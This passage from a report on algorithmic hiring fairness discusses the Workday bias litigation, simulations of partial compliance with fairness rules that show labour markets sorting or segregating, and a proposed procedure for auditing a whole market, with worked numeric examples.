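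These rulings decide who may sue and on what legal theory. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse class actions on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its filings. Workday argues that employers make the decisions and choose which features to switch on, and that for most members of the collective there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also argues that plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

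Comparing employers is the right approach, but this comparison proves little. Most job applications end in rejection or silence, so both sets of employers would produce such reports even if the software were biased. A useful test would measure how much more often older applicants were rejected than younger ones, then compare that gap between employers with the feature and employers without it. The data Workday handed over contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert couldn't analyse age.

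### Who answers for an outcome no single firm caused

The agency theory gives applicants someone to sue when one vendor's score lies behind many rejections. It helps them less when the harm comes from a combination of separate decisions. Two employers can each select equal shares of both groups, yet a larger share of one group can be rejected by both. A plaintiff must identify a particular practice that causes a disparity, and neither employer's practice causes one on its own. The Office of Legal Counsel would enforce this requirement strictly, so that businesses aren't liable for disparities they did not create.

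People whom every employer rejects may have no legal claim even in principle because, as Bommasani and colleagues note, they may not share a race, sex or other protected trait. The researchers suggest that agencies monitor how much employers depend on the same vendors and use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' data. They also raise competition law, which bars employers from agreeing on wages, because employers that pool data through one vendor might reduce competition for workers.

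Regulators seem better placed than courts to deal with this problem. A lawsuit needs a defendant who did something wrong, while a regulator could require a vendor to offer its clients different models, or let rejected applicants retake a test sooner, without blaming anyone.

### When only some employers comply

Enforcement against single firms has another weakness, because applicants and jobs move between firms that follow a rule and firms that don't. Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton, in *Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance*, simulated a labour market with 50 employers and varied how many enforced demographic parity, while the rest hired on score alone. Each applicant had only a group and a score, and group B was disadvantaged. In some simulations, each group kept a fixed, slight preference for one type of employer. In others, the groups changed where they applied after seeing the previous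 round's results.

Dai and colleagues tested two versions of parity. Under global parity, an employer's hires match each group's share of the whole population. Under local parity, the employer hires the same share of applicants from each group. They found that when k% of employers complied, the benefit could be far less than k% of the benefit of full compliance, and that the shortfall was worse under global parity.

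A simplified example shows why. Suppose 200 people from each group compete for 180 jobs, split evenly between two employers. When both hire on score, they take 120 people from A (60%) and 60 from B (30%). One employer then adopts global parity and hires 45 people from each group. Applicants move to wherever their group has better odds, until there is nothing to gain from moving:

| | A: hired / applied | B: hired / applied | B's share of new hires |
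|---|---|---|---|
| Employer with global parity | 45 / 75 (60%) | 45 / 150 (30%) | 50% |
| Employer that hires on score | 75 / 125 (60%) | 15 / 50 (30%) | 17% |

Group B still gets only 60 jobs in total, so compliance by half the market has changed only where people work. The example assumes that people move freely and that strong and weak applicants move alike, which makes it more extreme than most real markets. It also shows how non-compliance can go undetected, because an auditor who checks what share of each group's applicants each employer hires will find the same rates at both. Dai and colleagues also found this in simulations where employers used global parity and applicants adapted. Under the four-fifths rule, both employers would fail with a ratio of 0.5, including the one trying to comply.

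Local parity can lead to a different problem, segregation. Suppose the complying employer instead accepts 45% of each group's applicants. Members of A have better odds at the other employer and members of B have worse odds there, so A's applicants leave the complying employer and B's applicants move to it. Eventually, the complying employer hires 90 people from B and the other hires 90 from A. The groups have equal numbers of jobs but are completely segregated, and the complying employer passes any test that covers only its own applicants. Dai and colleagues report that local parity can produce extreme segregation in their model.

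Real applicants know less about their odds than the simulated ones and often apply to both types of employer, so the simulations don't predict how large these effects would be. They still give auditors a reason to check who applies and who ends up employed, in addition to selection rates, and to prefer a rule that covers the whole market.

### Auditing a whole market

No law described here requires a system-level audit, but the research points to a workable procedure.

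1. **Choose the outcome that matters to the person.** For a mortgage, this is at least one offer. For college, it may be a place together with enough money to take it up. The auditor also chooses a fairness rule for that outcome and the groups to compare.
2. **Test each position or product separately.** This catches the gaps that pooling hides.
3. **Link each person's decisions across firms.** The auditor needs a common identifier, a list of everywhere the person applied, and the result of each application. People who never applied to some firms belong in the analysis too, because unequal access can produce a gap by itself.
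4. **Compare the results with an independence baseline.** For each person, multiply the refusal rates of the firms to which that person applied. The average of these products is the share of people whom all their chosen firms would refuse if the decisions were unrelated.
5. **Look for the cause of any excess.** The auditor can repeat the comparison among people with similar qualifications, and run the same applicants through several firms' models to see which ones fail together.
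6. **Retest the market after any correction.** Correcting each firm alone can widen the overall gap, and applicants may respond by applying elsewhere, so the auditor should measure again once they have had time to do so.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply to the same three employers. The employers refuse 30%, 50% and 60% of each group, so each satisfies demographic parity. If their decisions were independent, all three would refuse 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 9% of applicants, or 90 people in each group. An auditor finds that all three refused 100 people in A and 200 in B. That is close to the expected 90 in A but more than twice as many in B, a difference that no employer could have seen in its own records.

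The four-fifths rule would miss this even if a regulator applied it to the whole market. In group A, 90% of people got at least one acceptance, and in group B 80% did, a ratio of 0.89. A market audit should therefore also compare the shares of people who got no acceptances.

### Missing data and access

The third step is the hardest in practice. Large US employers file workforce reports with the EEOC, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that these contain only anonymous totals, so nobody can use them to follow one person from firm to firm. Linking named applications would create a sensitive record of each applicant's job search. Where privacy concerns prevent even anonymous linking, Bommasani and colleagues suggest monitoring unemployment rates and the length of job searches. These measures could show that people are being shut out, but not which algorithms are responsible.

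Group data may become scarcer. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the workforce reports. Many applicants decline to state their race, and employers have less reason to ask when the Justice Department regards attention to racial outcomes as a step towards discrimination. But an employer that stops collecting the data takes a risk, because the current guidelines let agencies infer adverse impact from missing records if a group is underrepresented in the job. In Europe, the AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias.

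Researchers' access to vendors' data depends mostly on goodwill. Pymetrics shared its data voluntarily, under an agreement that protected company secrets and expired at the end of 2025. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same. They ask legislators to consider giving researchers a legal right of access, like the one the EU's Digital Services Act created for data from very large online platforms. A vendor that serves many employers already holds linked results for the same applicants, so auditors with this right could measure, without building a new database, how often its clients reject the same people. They still couldn't measure this across vendors, even though models from different companies can reject the same people when they are trained on the same data.
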